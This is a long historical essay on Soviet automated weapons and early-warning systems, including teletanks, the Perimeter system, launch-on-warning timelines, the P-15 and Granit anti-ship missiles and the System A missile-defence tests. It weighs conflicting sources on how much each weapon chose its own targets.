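# Soviet automated weapons and warning systems of the Cold War, and what they suggest about automated weapons today

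## What was automated in Soviet forces, and why

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union automated more and more of the work of fighting a war and watching for the start of one. Its navy had anti-ship missiles that found their own targets near the end of their flight. Computers could control the firing of some air and missile defences. Satellites watched the American missile fields for launches, and the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer model to estimate how near a nuclear attack might be. The most famous system, Perimeter (also called the Dead Hand), was meant to order nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were already dead.

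People still did part of the work in each case. Which part they did is a better guide to the danger than how sophisticated the machine was, and most of these machines were fairly crude.

### The steps of an attack

In any attack, whether on one ship or on a continent, a person or machine has to detect an object, identify it as a target, decide to attack it, fire, and guide the weapon until it hits. Designers can automate one of these steps and leave the others to people. For example, a radar may detect an object, and an officer may identify it and give the order to fire. The missile then guides itself with a seeker, a sensor in its nose that finds a target and steers the missile towards it.

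Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide the work even more finely, separating tracking, prioritizing targets, aiming, timing the shot and detonating the warhead. They argue that calling a machine "autonomous" means little unless one specifies which task it does alone. They give the example of a mine and a toaster, which both run on a simple mechanical switch without supervision and differ in risk only because their tasks differ.

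An automated system carries out a fixed sequence of steps by itself when certain conditions are met, as a programmable thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. The Soviet systems were of this type. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that such systems can be very reliable in situations their designers foresaw but often perform badly in others, because they can only follow the designers' rules.

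An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The sea mine is the old and simple example of a weapon that fires with nobody deciding at that moment. A crew lays it and sails away. Days or months later a hull touches it, or a ship's magnetic field sets it off, and it explodes. People chose the stretch of water, but nobody chose the ship, and the mine has no means of telling a destroyer from a ferry. (One can argue about whether a mine "selects" anything. Scharre and Horowitz would call it merely automatic.)

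A semi-autonomous system does part of the work of finding, choosing or attacking a target but needs a person to make at least one of the decisions. One example is a homing missile that chases only the aircraft its operator chose. A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves, as when the officer in charge of an air-defence battery must press a button before each launch. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. The same battery would then fire on its own while the officer watched, ready to switch it off.

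The hardware in those two arrangements can be identical. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a current example, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out an entire mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still approved or refused each strike. Orders and operating procedure put the operator back in the loop. So a description of what a Soviet weapon could do, which is often all that survives, doesn't show how its crews used it.

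There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the main American directive classifies weapons primarily by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, and only secondarily by how advanced the technology is. Those categories are under review. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Still, a test based on the operator's role is very useful for history because it applies equally well to a missile from 1960 and a drone from 2026.

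### Remote control: the teletanks

Remote control is different from automation, and the Soviet army had it early. The teletank was a radio-controlled tank, usually a T-26 light tank with hydraulic gear to work its controls. According to Popular Science's *Tale of the Teletank*, the operator could sit more than a kilometre away, usually in a crewed T-26 following behind, and pressed rows of buttons to steer the empty tank and fire its machine gun or flamethrower. The tank sent back no picture or sound, so the operator had to drive it over broken ground by watching it from a distance, and the driving was halting and imprecise.

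The Soviet army sent two battalions of teletanks into Finland in the Winter War of 1939–1940. They seem to have fought at the Battle of Summa, though combat records are sparse. The teletanks had little future. The National Interest's *Russia Tried to Conquer Finland with Flamethrower Robot Tanks* cites a Soviet report from early 1941 that found the control equipment prohibitively expensive, even without the cost of the two tanks. The state had also executed the head of the research bureau behind the programme during Stalin's purges.

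A person controlled every step of a teletank's attack. The tank acted by itself only if it lost the radio signal. It then stopped after about half a minute and sat with its engine idling until contact returned. A homing missile has more autonomy, though it looks far less like a robot.

### Too few minutes

Soviet planners had two main reasons to automate, and the more obvious one was the lack of time to respond to an attack. An early-warning system uses satellites, radars and computers to detect a missile attack before the missiles land. General-Colonel Varfolomei Korobushin was a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based nuclear missiles, and had been responsible for the service's control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reproduces a December 1992 interview in which he gave a timetable for a nuclear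 attack.

By his figures, satellites detected a launch about 30 minutes before impact. Commanders treated the attack as confirmed only after radar had established where the missiles were heading, about 14 minutes before the first would land. The leaders then had more than 10 minutes to decide. Their order reached every launch site in the country in 13 seconds, and missiles in silos needed 60 seconds to get ready.

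Korobushin thought this was more than enough, but it looks tight. Fourteen minutes less ten leaves four, and the order and the preparation take another minute and 13 seconds. That leaves under three minutes for the missiles to leave their silos and get clear, assuming every component works the first time in a kind of war nobody has fought.

Automation also shortened the time needed to prepare missiles for launch. Korobushin recalled an early missile that needed 20 minutes of preparation. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) reports longer times from the 1960s, as remembered by General-Colonel Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine. He said it took five or six hours to fuel a missile and two or three more to fit the warhead. By the mid-1970s engineers had cut the mechanical steps to about a minute. After the radar confirmation, the slowest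 remaining step was the leadership's decision.

The obvious way to gain more time was to accept the satellite alarm without waiting 16 minutes for radar confirmation. Leaders could then have had more than twice as long to think, but they would have been relying on a single type of sensor, and people do not always judge that kind of risk well. They can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues summarise, participants with a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it failed to flag, and followed it against their own training when it was wrong.

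All these times are for missiles launched from the United States. In the early 1980s NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, and their flight was too short for this timetable. Warships and tanks face the same time pressure on a far smaller scale, when a missile is seconds away. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries whose forces had defences with a supervised automatic mode, for attacks too fast for a person to answer.

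### The fear of losing the leaders

The other reason was the fear of a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. According to Hines, the memory of the German surprise attack of June 1941 influenced all Soviet strategic planning, and American policy seemed to confirm the fear. Soviet officials read Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 White House paper on nuclear strategy, as a plan for a surprise strike on the leadership. Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party's defence-industry department, told Hines that the Pershing II missiles could only be meant for the leaders in Moscow, since they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

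American officials gave Hines a different account of the directive. They said they had let its substance leak so that Soviet leaders would know their personal power and their state were at risk, and would be more careful. But members of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, were far down the target list. The threat still gave Soviet leaders a reason to arrange for retaliation that could proceed without them.

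The communications network made things worse. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the Rocket Forces' science and technology committee, complained that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only two per cent of its missiles in retaliation. The Rocket Forces' own institute estimated ten per cent.

A government with this problem can give subordinate commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, which is called predelegation. For example, a regional commander might have permission to fire if Moscow has been destroyed. But predelegation increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, told Hines that in the early 1970s the staff had instead sought absolute central control, to prevent any unauthorised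 launch. Automation must have appealed to people who wanted both central control and certain retaliation, though this is an inference from those two aims, and no witness put it quite that way.

Engineers first built an automated network that sent orders by several routes at once, including telephone and radio. They then added the command rocket, a missile that carries a radio transmitter and broadcasts launch orders to other missiles as it flies, so that an order could get through even if the cables were destroyed. Perimeter went further and is the standard example of a fail-deadly design, in which losing contact with the commanders makes firing more likely. The teletank, by contrast, stopped when it lost its signal.

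Horowitz and colleagues propose that, in general, the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more risk it will accept from automation. The Soviet Union fits this rule, but this is weak evidence for it because they use Perimeter as one of their illustrations.

### Three ways to plan for a nuclear attack

The machines a country needs depend on when it plans to fire. Pre-emption means striking an enemy who is preparing a nuclear attack before that attack begins. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, distinguish this from a simple first strike because the pre-empting side believes the other is already preparing to attack. A country that plans to pre-empt needs good intelligence about its enemy's intentions more than it needs fast radar. If it wrongly concludes that an attack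 is coming, it will start a nuclear war itself.

Launch on warning means firing after detecting an attack and before it arrives. Soviet planners called it a retaliatory-meeting strike, since the two sides' missiles would pass each other in flight. Everything in Korobushin's timetable serves this posture, from the sensors to the 13-second order to the missiles ready within a minute. Hines cites lectures at the Soviet General Staff academy in the mid-1970s that called for the warning to reach the high command within three to four minutes. The great danger of this posture is a false alarm, because leaders must decide before any warhead has landed and confirmed the attack.

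Ride-out retaliation means absorbing the attack and striking back with whatever survives. A false alarm does little harm under this posture, because leaders can wait to see whether the attack is real. But it works only if missiles, communications and a person or system with authority to give the order survive a nuclear attack. Many Soviet officers hated the idea. Marshal Andrei Grechko, defence minister until 1976, reportedly compared it to repeating 1941 by waiting for a blow on the head.

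The choice between pre-emption and retaliation also affects targets. Danilevich said that a pre-emptive strike would have targeted American missile silos, airfields and command centres, and a retaliatory one cities. There would be little point in retaliating against silos whose missiles had already been launched.

According to Hines, the Soviet military prepared for all three at once, though the witnesses disagree about which one it intended to use.

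### Where the evidence comes from

Soviet documents would settle many of these questions, but few are available. Hines tried repeatedly to get into the Party and Defence Ministry archives in the early 1990s and found that almost everything after 1963 was closed. The remaining sources are interviews, memoirs, American intelligence and technical reconstructions, in which engineers use orbits, radar sites and surviving hardware to work out what a system could have done.

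Korobushin's timetable comes from the most important set of interviews. They were part of a study that BDM, an American contractor, completed for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1995. Hines, the study's senior author, used the same material in a doctoral thesis. The study's interview volume contains testimony from 22 Soviet officers, officials and analysts, and from seven Americans. Hines asked different people the same questions where he could, tried to interview them alone, and went back to the best informed over three or four years.

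It is still a record of ageing men talking to a former enemy. Some disliked tape recorders, so parts of it come from notes or from the interviewer's memory shortly afterwards. Korobushin's interview comes from notes, and Kataev was in the room and joined in. Hines warns that his witnesses contradicted each other on details, such as how many minutes it took to launch a missile. The 30, 14 and 13 are therefore best read as the figures of one well-placed officer who had run the system he was praising.

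Some contradictions have an innocent explanation. Korobushin insisted that nobody had considered limited nuclear strikes, even in theory, but Danilevich described General Staff debates about them from 1978 onwards. Both may have been honest, since the debates apparently never left the General Staff and Korobushin served in the Rocket Forces. Memoirs have the same limits, and the designers and commanders who write them are also tempted to defend their life's work.

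American intelligence was closer to the events, but it had to infer intentions largely from the weapons it could see. Hines found that Soviet factories often kept producing missiles because the defence industry wanted the work, so the size of the arsenal was a poor guide to Soviet war plans. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not persuaded that industry had so much influence. Arguments inside Washington also distorted the estimates. Hines admits that in the early 1980s he overstated Soviet readiness for a conventional attack while trying to talk colleagues out of the belief that Moscow would use nuclear weapons almost casually.

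Other contradictions are harder to reconcile. General Korobushin told Hines in 1992 that the Dead Hand was in place. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said he had helped design it, told Hines and colleagues that the military had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

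## Anti-ship missiles that chose their own targets: the P-15 and the Granit

Nobody has ever had to rely on Perimeter, so its history depends largely on whose account one believes. There is firmer evidence about the P-15, a Soviet anti-ship missile. Egyptian, Syrian and Indian crews fired dozens of them at ships between 1967 and 1973, and both sides could count the ships that had been sunk. The later P-700 Granit was meant to do much more, but it has no known combat record, and many of the claims about it are hard to trace to anyone in a position to know.

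### How the P-15 found a ship

The Soviet design bureau Raduga developed the P-15 Termit in the 1950s as a cheap missile for small boats. NATO called it the Styx. It entered service in 1960, weighed more than two tonnes, flew at about nine-tenths of the speed of sound and had a range of roughly 40 km. The warhead weighed about half a tonne, and any fuel left at impact also burned.

The crew found a ship on the boat's radar, judged whether it was an enemy, and read off its bearing and distance. They then fired the missile along that bearing. An autopilot kept it on course and an altimeter kept it a hundred metres or more above the sea. The missile's own radar switched on about 11 km from the target's expected position.

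This seeker swung its beam in a small circle around the line of flight. A ship dead ahead returned an equally strong echo all the way round. A ship off to one side returned an echo that rose and fell with each turn of the beam, and the electronics steered until the rise and fall disappeared. The missile then descended towards the source of the echo until it hit. (Some later versions homed on heat instead.)

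The P-15 had to search for its target because the target kept moving. The missile took a little over two minutes to cover 40 km, and in that time a destroyer at 30 knots travels about two kilometres. But the seeker could respond only to the strength and position of an echo. It could not recognise a flag or a gun turret, and a large merchant ship can return a stronger echo than a destroyer.

The crew chose a ship, and the missile's seeker then locked onto a radar echo. If only one ship was in front of the seeker, the echo came from the ship the crew had chosen, and the P-15 was a semi-autonomous weapon, much like present-day drones that guide themselves over the last stretch to a target their operator picked. The same missile fired towards a crowded anchorage was much closer to an autonomous weapon, because it could lock onto a ship the crew had not chosen.

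### The Eilat and the Orit

On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats fired four P-15s at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said. Three hit, in the first use of such missiles in combat. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994), a thesis by an American naval officer who collected every combat firing he could find, gives 47 dead and 91 wounded in a crew of 250. Israeli intelligence knew about the missiles in Port Said, but nobody had told the captain, and his crew did nothing to stop the incoming missiles. Schulte suggests that the fourth missed because too little of the ship showed above the water for its seeker to find.

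The second target was the *Orit*, a fishing boat about 20 metres long, which sank off the Egyptian coast in May 1970 after two P-15s exploded above it. Pinko, a former Israeli naval officer, writes in *Orit* that two of the four people aboard died. Schulte writes that two men were aboard and both escaped unharmed. Pinko's account is more convincing on this point because he names the dead and describes the recovery of their bodies.

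It is less clear who made the mistake. Two Israeli missile boats were nearby with their jammers on, and Pinko at one point describes the Egyptians as firing towards them. Israeli investigators therefore considered whether their own jamming had diverted the missiles onto the *Orit*, but rejected the idea. A retired Egyptian admiral supported their conclusion in a 2020 interview, saying that his boats had seen the *Orit* on radar, taken it for an Israeli intelligence ship and fired at it deliberately. If he remembered correctly after fifty years, his crews misidentified the fishing boat and the missiles' seekers worked as designed. Otherwise, the seekers may have lost their intended targets and locked onto the *Orit* instead.

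Israeli navy boats had recorded the transmissions from the P-15s' seekers, and the recordings showed the seekers locking on to a small boat with a weak radar echo. Until then the navy had assumed that the P-15 could hit only large ships and that its own new missile boats were too small to be at risk.

### Karachi, 1971

India's attack on Karachi in December 1971 depended on its commanders' assumption that any ship on their radar within 75 miles of the harbour at night was probably a Pakistani warship. They assumed this because Pakistan had warned merchant ships to stay at least that far away between sunset and dawn. Indian Defence Review's *1971 War* (2020) reprints India's official history of the raid, K. P. Gopal Rao's recollections as the task group's commander, and the Pakistan Navy's account.

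On the night of 4 December the missile boat *Nirghat* fired two P-15s at a contact to the north-west and sank the destroyer *Khaibar*. A third missile, from the *Veer*, destroyed the wooden minesweeper *Muhafiz*. Kaiser Aeronaut (2010), a Pakistani blog on military history, gives 33 dead on the *Muhafiz*. The commonly repeated figure for the *Khaibar* is 222, but it comes here from doc.surf's *Operation Trident (1971)*, which is only a copy of an online encyclopedia article. The crews did not know what was attacking them. Gunners on the *Khaibar* shot at what they took for an aircraft, and the ship's last signal reported an air raid.

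Between those two attacks a third boat, the *Nipat*, fired two missiles at a contact to the north-east, which Gopal Rao had classified as a large unidentified ship. It was the *Venus Challenger*, a Liberian merchant ship sailing without lights towards Karachi at 16 knots, and it sank within eight minutes. Kaiser Aeronaut writes that nobody knew what the *Nipat* had hit until navy divers found the wreck after the war.

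Gopal Rao later heard, from shipping circles and foreign military attachés among others, that the ship had been carrying American ammunition for the Pakistani forces. That may be true, but nobody in the task group knew it when the missiles were fired. The crew had relied on a rule about that stretch of water at night, and the missile's seeker could not identify a ship that was an exception to it.

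The raid nearly caused a worse accident. As the Indian ships withdrew in some confusion, the *Veer* mistook Gopal Rao's own frigate, the *Kiltan*, for a Pakistani warship and got a missile ready. Once launched, the missile would have homed on the *Kiltan* as readily as on the *Khaibar*. According to the official history, restored radio contact prevented the launch. According to Gopal Rao, the *Veer*'s engines came back to full power just then and her captain decided not to fire. Admiral Kohli, who headed India's Western Naval Command, later wrote that the different types of vessel had been using different friend-or-foe codes, and that nobody had checked this before the raid.

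Two days later, people who could see their target did no better. Pakistani naval observers, sent up in an aircraft to identify the target, mistook their own frigate *Zulfiqar* for an Indian missile boat, and a Pakistani jet strafed it, killing several of the crew. But the pilot broke off when the ship managed to identify itself, which would not have stopped a P-15.

India attacked again on 8 December with a single missile boat, the *Vinash*. This was the P-15's most autonomous use, as the missiles flew towards a harbour approach full of anchored ships. Swarajya's *On This Day in 1971, Indian Navy Once Again Targeted Karachi* reports that the boat fired all four of its missiles. One hit the oil tanks at Keamari, and the other three hit a Pakistani naval tanker, the Panamanian tanker *Gulf Star* and the British merchant ship *Harmattan*. Schulte counts only two missiles that night, one that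 hit the tanks and one that hit a British ship. The Pakistan Navy's account adds that the missile that hit the tanks first flew over the anchored ships. It is not known why its seeker did not select one of them.

Harry's (2005) list of Indian naval victories also names the *Harmattan* and the *Gulf Star* as victims. With the *Venus Challenger*, that makes three merchant ships in two nights, more than the number of warships in the *Indian Defence Review* account of the first raid.

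### Jamming and chaff, 1973

When Israel fought the Syrian and Egyptian navies in October 1973, the P-15 stopped hitting its targets. Schulte lists six actions in which Syrian or Egyptian crews fired a total of 47 missiles without a hit: eight in the first battle off Latakia, 16 off Baltim in Egypt, 12 in a second battle off Latakia, three off Tartus, and four in each of two smaller actions. Other counts run to 54 or 55 missiles, also without a hit.

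Israel needed protection against the P-15 because its own Gabriel missile had about half the range, so its boats had to sail within the P-15's range for 20 to 30 minutes before they could fire. Rabinovich's *Navy* describes how an electronics officer, Herut Tsemach, designed the protection without ever having a P-15 to examine, by trying to work out what his counterpart in Leningrad would have put inside it.

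Tsemach's first measure was jamming. A receiver on the boat measured the wavelength and pulse rate of the seeker's radar, and a transmitter sent back similar pulses. Strong enough pulses mask the real echo, and pulses with the right timing look like the echo of a ship somewhere else, so the missile flies there.

The second was chaff, a cloud of thin aluminium strips that reflects radar. The strips work best when they are about half the radar's wavelength long, which is about one and a half centimetres for a 10-gigahertz radar. The U.S. Naval Institute's *U.S. Navy Electronic Warfare, Part 2* (1979) gives that length and adds that a tenth of a pound of chaff returns as much echo as a large bomber. A boat could fire rockets full of these strips to surround itself with false targets that a missile was more likely to choose than the boat.

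Both measures exploited the weakness that had sunk the merchant ships. The seeker accepted a strong echo without identifying its source, so it would accept a false one too. Schulte found that whenever an alert crew used jamming, decoys or evasive manoeuvres, the whole salvo missed. His overall figures combine missiles of all makes, which hit 91 per cent of the time against ships with no defences, 68 per cent against ships that had defences but did not use them, and 26 per cent against ships that used them. These rates rest on small samples from very different wars. Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy likewise considers the engagements since 1994 too few to settle whether missiles or defences now have the advantage.

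Chaff may not fully explain the misses in 1973. At Baltim the Egyptian boats fired from close to their maximum range and fled at once, which probably hurt their accuracy. The Israeli boats were also small, fast and hard to hit. But the *Orit* had shown that small size alone was no protection, and 47 misses in a row are hard to explain without the deception.

Non-Soviet missiles also hit the wrong targets. Off Latakia and Tartus, the Syrian boats hid behind merchant ships, came out to fire and went back. Israeli Gabriel missiles hit several of the merchant ships, one of which, a Soviet vessel, sank.

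A missile that misses its target because of a decoy keeps flying and can hit something else. In 1982, during the Falklands War, the British frigate *Ambuscade* used chaff to draw off two Exocets, French-made missiles with radar seekers. According to Schulte, they passed through the chaff cloud, locked on to the supply ship *Atlantic Conveyor* and killed 12 people. The four P-15s that Egyptian boats fired at Israeli landing ships in 1973 exploded somewhere inland.

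Deceiving a missile also depends on knowing roughly what kind of seeker it uses. In 2006 a Chinese-designed missile hit an Israeli missile boat off Lebanon. Naval officials told Rabinovich that they had not known Hezbollah had the missile, so nobody had set the boat's equipment to counter it.

The record of the P-15 in these actions, with the main disagreements, is as follows.

| Action | P-15s fired | Result | Deaths |
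|---|---|---|---|
| *Eilat*, October 1967 | 4 | 3 hits, destroyer sunk | 47 |
| *Orit*, May 1970 | 3 or 4 | No direct hit, fishing boat sunk | 2 (Pinko); none (Schulte) |
| Karachi, 4 December 1971 | 6 (Indian Defence Review); 7 (Schulte) | 5 hits on three ships, all sunk; Schulte counts 6 hits | 33 on the *Muhafiz*; perhaps 222 on the *Khaibar*; unknown on the *Venus Challenger* |
| Karachi, 8 December 1971 | 4 (Swarajya); 2 (Schulte) | Oil tanks and one to three ships hit | No reliable figure |
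| Syrian and Egyptian coasts, October 1973 | 47 (Schulte); 54 (Rabinovich) | No hits | None |

### The loss of the Musson

On 16 April 1987 an RM-15M, a P-15 converted for practice, sank the Soviet corvette *Musson* in the Sea of Japan. The *Musson* was practising air defence with two other vessels, and missile boats fired two RM-15Ms for them to shoot at. One of them, fired from 21 km away, struck the *Musson*'s port side. Fuel and oxidiser spread over the ship and caught fire, and after about six hours the flames reached the ammunition. Naval Today's *Pacific Fleet Lays Wreaths to Corvette Musson Sank 25 Years Ago* (2012), which draws on the Russian navy, gives 39 dead and 37 rescued.

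The evidence doesn't support listing the *Musson* incident as a case of a missile choosing the wrong ship. Naval Today reports nothing about a seeker locking on. Its only explanation, which it calls "one view", is that the *Musson*'s own fire damaged the missile, which then went out of control and veered into the ship. This is plausible, since the *Musson* had launched two missiles and fired its gun. The S-200 anti-aircraft missile that hit an airliner in 2001 is a better candidate for a homing error during an exercise.

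### Finding the carrier among its escorts

The Soviet navy's most important task was sinking American aircraft carriers. A seeker that homed on any strong echo was of little use for this, because a carrier sails with escorts and supply ships that also return echoes.

The navy had earlier relied on a person to choose the target. CMANO-DB, a database for a naval war game and so a modest authority, says this was done with a missile NATO called the Shaddock. As the missile neared the target, a radio link sent the seeker's picture back to an operator on the launching vessel, who picked a ship and locked the seeker on to it. The missile then descended and attacked on its own. Because this kind of radio link needs a nearly straight path, the missile had to fly high enough to stay in view of the vessel, where defenders could also see it, and the vessel had to wait for it to near the target.

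The Granit was designed to work without an operator. In the most detailed account, on the site MilitaryRussia (2017), the weapons historian Dmitry Kornev, who runs the site, writes that the research project called for a missile that could choose the main target in a formation without communicating with the vessel that fired it. The designers finished a preliminary design in 1969, full development began in 1970, and the missile entered service in 1983. The project was partly a response to the new American F-14 fighter and its long-range Phoenix missiles. The planners wanted at least 20 missiles to arrive together to overwhelm such defences.

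The result was enormous. A Granit was ten metres long and weighed seven tonnes, with a range of about 550 km and a top speed of around two and a half times that of sound. It could carry 750 kg of explosive or a 500-kiloton nuclear warhead. Rogoway (2017), in *Watch Russia’s Only Operational Battlecruiser Launch A Massive “Shipwreck” Anti-Ship Missile*, counts 20 on each Kirov-class cruiser and 24 on each Oscar-class submarine. ("Shipwreck" was NATO's name for it.)

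### A Granit attack, step by step

The launching vessel could not detect a target hundreds of kilometres beyond its horizon, so it relied on other sensors. Kornev names two systems. In one, Tu-95 aircraft or Ka-25 helicopters found the ships and passed on their position. The other, Legenda, was a network of ocean-surveillance satellites. Some carried a radar powered by a small nuclear reactor, and others detected ships' radar and radio signals. The network drew wide attention in January 1978, when one of its reactor-powered satellites, Kosmos 954, fell and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada.

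Satellites solved only part of the problem. A listening satellite cannot find a ship that keeps its transmitters off, and any reported position goes out of date. Even at full speed, a Granit took ten minutes or more on its longest flights, and in ten minutes a carrier at 30 knots moves over nine kilometres. Rogoway writes that the missiles "supposedly" had a connection to the satellites and could take updates in flight, and his caution seems justified.

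The crew then fired some or all of the missiles aboard in a salvo. Each missile flew on inertial guidance, calculating its position from its own measured movements. Near the target area, the missiles had to search for the ships, and accounts differ from this point on.

In Kornev's version, the missiles in a salvo detect the formation by radar and exchange data by radio. Their onboard computers compare the targets by size and distance from the expected position, pick out the largest, and divide the targets among the missiles according to the target type the crew entered before launch. The missiles then switch off their radars, drop low and fly to where their targets should be. At the end they switch the radars back on and come in from different directions at the same moment.

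In the best-known account, Rogoway's, one missile climbs and searches while the rest stay low. It classifies the ships and assigns them to the others, and if the defenders shoot it down, another climbs to replace it. This account gave the Granit its reputation as an early robot swarm, but Rogoway gives no source for it. Kornev, who names the subsystems, describes the data exchange but doesn't mention a leader or a replacement for one. The story may still be true, since having only one missile search from high up would be a sensible way to keep most of the radars silent. But the evidence that the missiles exchanged data is much stronger than the evidence that they replaced a leader that was shot down.

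CMANO-DB gives a third version, in which the climbing missile sends its radar data back to the launching vessel for further instructions. This contradicts the purpose of the project as Kornev describes it, and the entry cites an online encyclopedia. The Earth's curvature also makes the claim less likely, because a missile would need to be about 13 km up to have a straight radio path to a ship 500 km away. A surface ship might manage that link while the missile was still high, but a submerged submarine could not, and submarines were among the main users. This version probably comes from confusing the Granit with the Shaddock.

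Citizendium's *P-700 3M-45 Granat* acknowledges more openly than most accounts that there is "substantial speculation" about how the missile navigated before its final approach.

Kornev describes two computers aboard the Granit running the same program while a third compared their answers. If the answers differed, a test found the faulty computer and switched it off. The designers later added a fourth so that the working three could be tested in rotation. Valka.cz's *P-700 Granit, SS-N-19 Shipwreck, 3M45*, an enthusiasts' page in rough translation, mentions only a three-processor machine, which may be the same arrangement before the fourth was added. These backups protected the missile against a broken computer, but a working computer could still produce a wrong result from a misleading radar echo.

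Choosing by size and position is also fairly crude. It would separate a carrier from a destroyer, but an oil tanker can be as large as a carrier, and one that had strayed near the expected position might well have been chosen as the target. Kornev also repeats a claim that the computers stored images of the main types of ship and formation, which might have helped them tell a tanker from a carrier. He presents this only as hearsay, so it is weak evidence.

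### What the tests showed

Published tests show that the Granit could hit a target at long range. CSIS's *Russian Navy Tests Antiship Missiles* reports an exercise in the Pacific in which ships, a submarine and possibly shore batteries fired Granits and three other types of missile at two targets. Seven missiles hit, at distances of 250 to 500 km according to the Russian news agency TASS. The report doesn't give the number fired or the types that hit. The launch that prompted Rogoway's article involved one missile, so it could not have tested target sharing between missiles.

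Testing how the missiles chose targets would require firing a full salvo at a group of hulks, one carrier-sized and several smaller, and recording where each missile went. Testing the claim that another missile takes over if the leader is lost would require destroying the leading missile in flight and watching the rest. The Soviet navy may have run both tests, but neither Kornev nor the other sources give any results.

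There is reasonably good evidence that the Granit was required to choose its own target, and the equipment Kornev lists is consistent with this. How well the finished missile met the requirement is unknown. The P-15's record is a reason for caution, because it also looked excellent until 1973, when it was used against a navy that had spent years studying how to fool it. The Granit's designers evidently expected such countermeasures. They gave the missile its own jammer, and Valka.cz describes a passive mode in which the seeker received signals without transmitting, which could in principle have let it home in on an enemy's jamming.

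### What the crew decided, and what it could no longer correct

A P-15 crew made nearly all the important decisions before launch. They chose the contact, decided that it was hostile, and picked the direction and the number of missiles. The missile selected its own target only in the last 11 km, which took a little over half a minute. The crew could not intervene during that time or in the minute and a half before it, so if the contact was actually the *Venus Challenger* or the *Kiltan*, they would learn this too late to stop the missile.

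A Granit crew decided less. They knew that a satellite or aircraft had reported a group of ships, and they entered a type of target, an expected position and the size of the salvo. If Kornev is right, they did not choose the ship. They had probably never detected it with their own sensors, and their missiles could then search an area that the crew couldn't see either. After launch, nobody could send the missiles new instructions if the report was out of date, a tanker had sailed into the area or Moscow had withdrawn the order. This was also true of the nuclear version, which had a 500-kiloton warhead. The Shaddock's operator caused tactical problems, but he could look at the picture and decline to lock on.

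## Air, missile and tank defences that fired under computer control

A crew that launched a P-15 or Granit missile could not correct a mistake afterwards, but they usually had some minutes to think beforehand. A crew defending against an incoming missile may have less time. A ballistic missile warhead falls at several kilometres a second, and an anti-tank rocket can cover its last hundred metres in less than half a second. Nobody can steer an interceptor by hand at those speeds, so Soviet engineers used computers and simpler electronics to do the steering, and sometimes the firing.

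People can still control such a weapon by limiting in advance where it can fire, how long it stays switched on, and what kind of object sets it off. A defence that reacts only to objects falling from space towards one city is tightly limited in place and target type, even if it stays switched on for years. These limits varied widely between Moscow's missile defences, the S-200 anti-aircraft missile and the Drozd system for tanks. The worst known accident involved the S-200, which left more decisions to its crew than the others did.

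### System A and the test of 4 March 1961

In the early 1950s, a group of marshals wrote to the Party's Central Committee to warn that the air defences then under construction could not stop ballistic missiles. Pavel Podvig, who studies Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, describes the letter in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Defense* (2013). Experts discussed the marshals' letter in September 1953. Nikolai Ostapenko, who took the minutes and later directed tests, told Malashevich in an interview in *Исповедь Главного конструктора* ("The Chief Designer's Confession") that some prominent scientists thought the problem could not be solved. Grigory Kisunko's calculations suggested otherwise, and in 1956 the government made him chief designer of System A, an experimental missile defence at a test range beside Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan.

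System A had to destroy a warhead in flight, whereas an air-defence missile only has to bring an aircraft down. A warhead also had only about a hundredth of an aircraft's reflecting surface. Ostapenko said that the fragmentation charge on the interceptor, the V-1000, required guidance accurate to 50 to 75 metres. HFUnderground's *V-1000/Griffon*, a weak source (it is a wiki page based on an online encyclopedia), gives the target's speed as 3 km a second. At that speed a warhead travels 75 metres in a fortieth of a second, so a timing error of that length would use up all the permitted guidance error.

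A long-range radar first detected the target. Three precision radars, set far apart, then tracked both the target and the interceptor, because the designers did not trust a single radar to be accurate enough. The M-40 computer calculated where and when the two paths could meet, guided the interceptor there and set off its charge at the right moment. According to computer-museum.ru, the M-40 performed up to 40,000 operations a second and had a working memory of 4,096 words of 36 bits, or about 18 kilobytes. In that fortieth of a second it could do about a thousand operations. It took in radar readings and sent out steering orders in a closed loop, so the next readings showed the effect of the previous orders.

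Ostapenko told Malashevich that in the first attempt, on 24 November 1960, a V-1000 interceptor passed close enough to an R-5 missile's warhead to destroy it, but the interceptor's charge failed to do so. HFUnderground dates the attempt to 29 November and reports that the interceptor carried no charge. Eleven more launches failed because components broke down.

HFUnderground lists some of the failures from December 1960. A valve in the computer failed on the 8th. On the 10th the software did not recognise the interceptor in flight. A radar receiver failed on the 17th, a radar operator made an error on the 23rd, and on the 25th the interceptor's second stage did not ignite. In three of these five attempts the system did not launch the interceptor in time. The dates may not be reliable, but the variety of faults is believable for a system with many new parts that all had to work.

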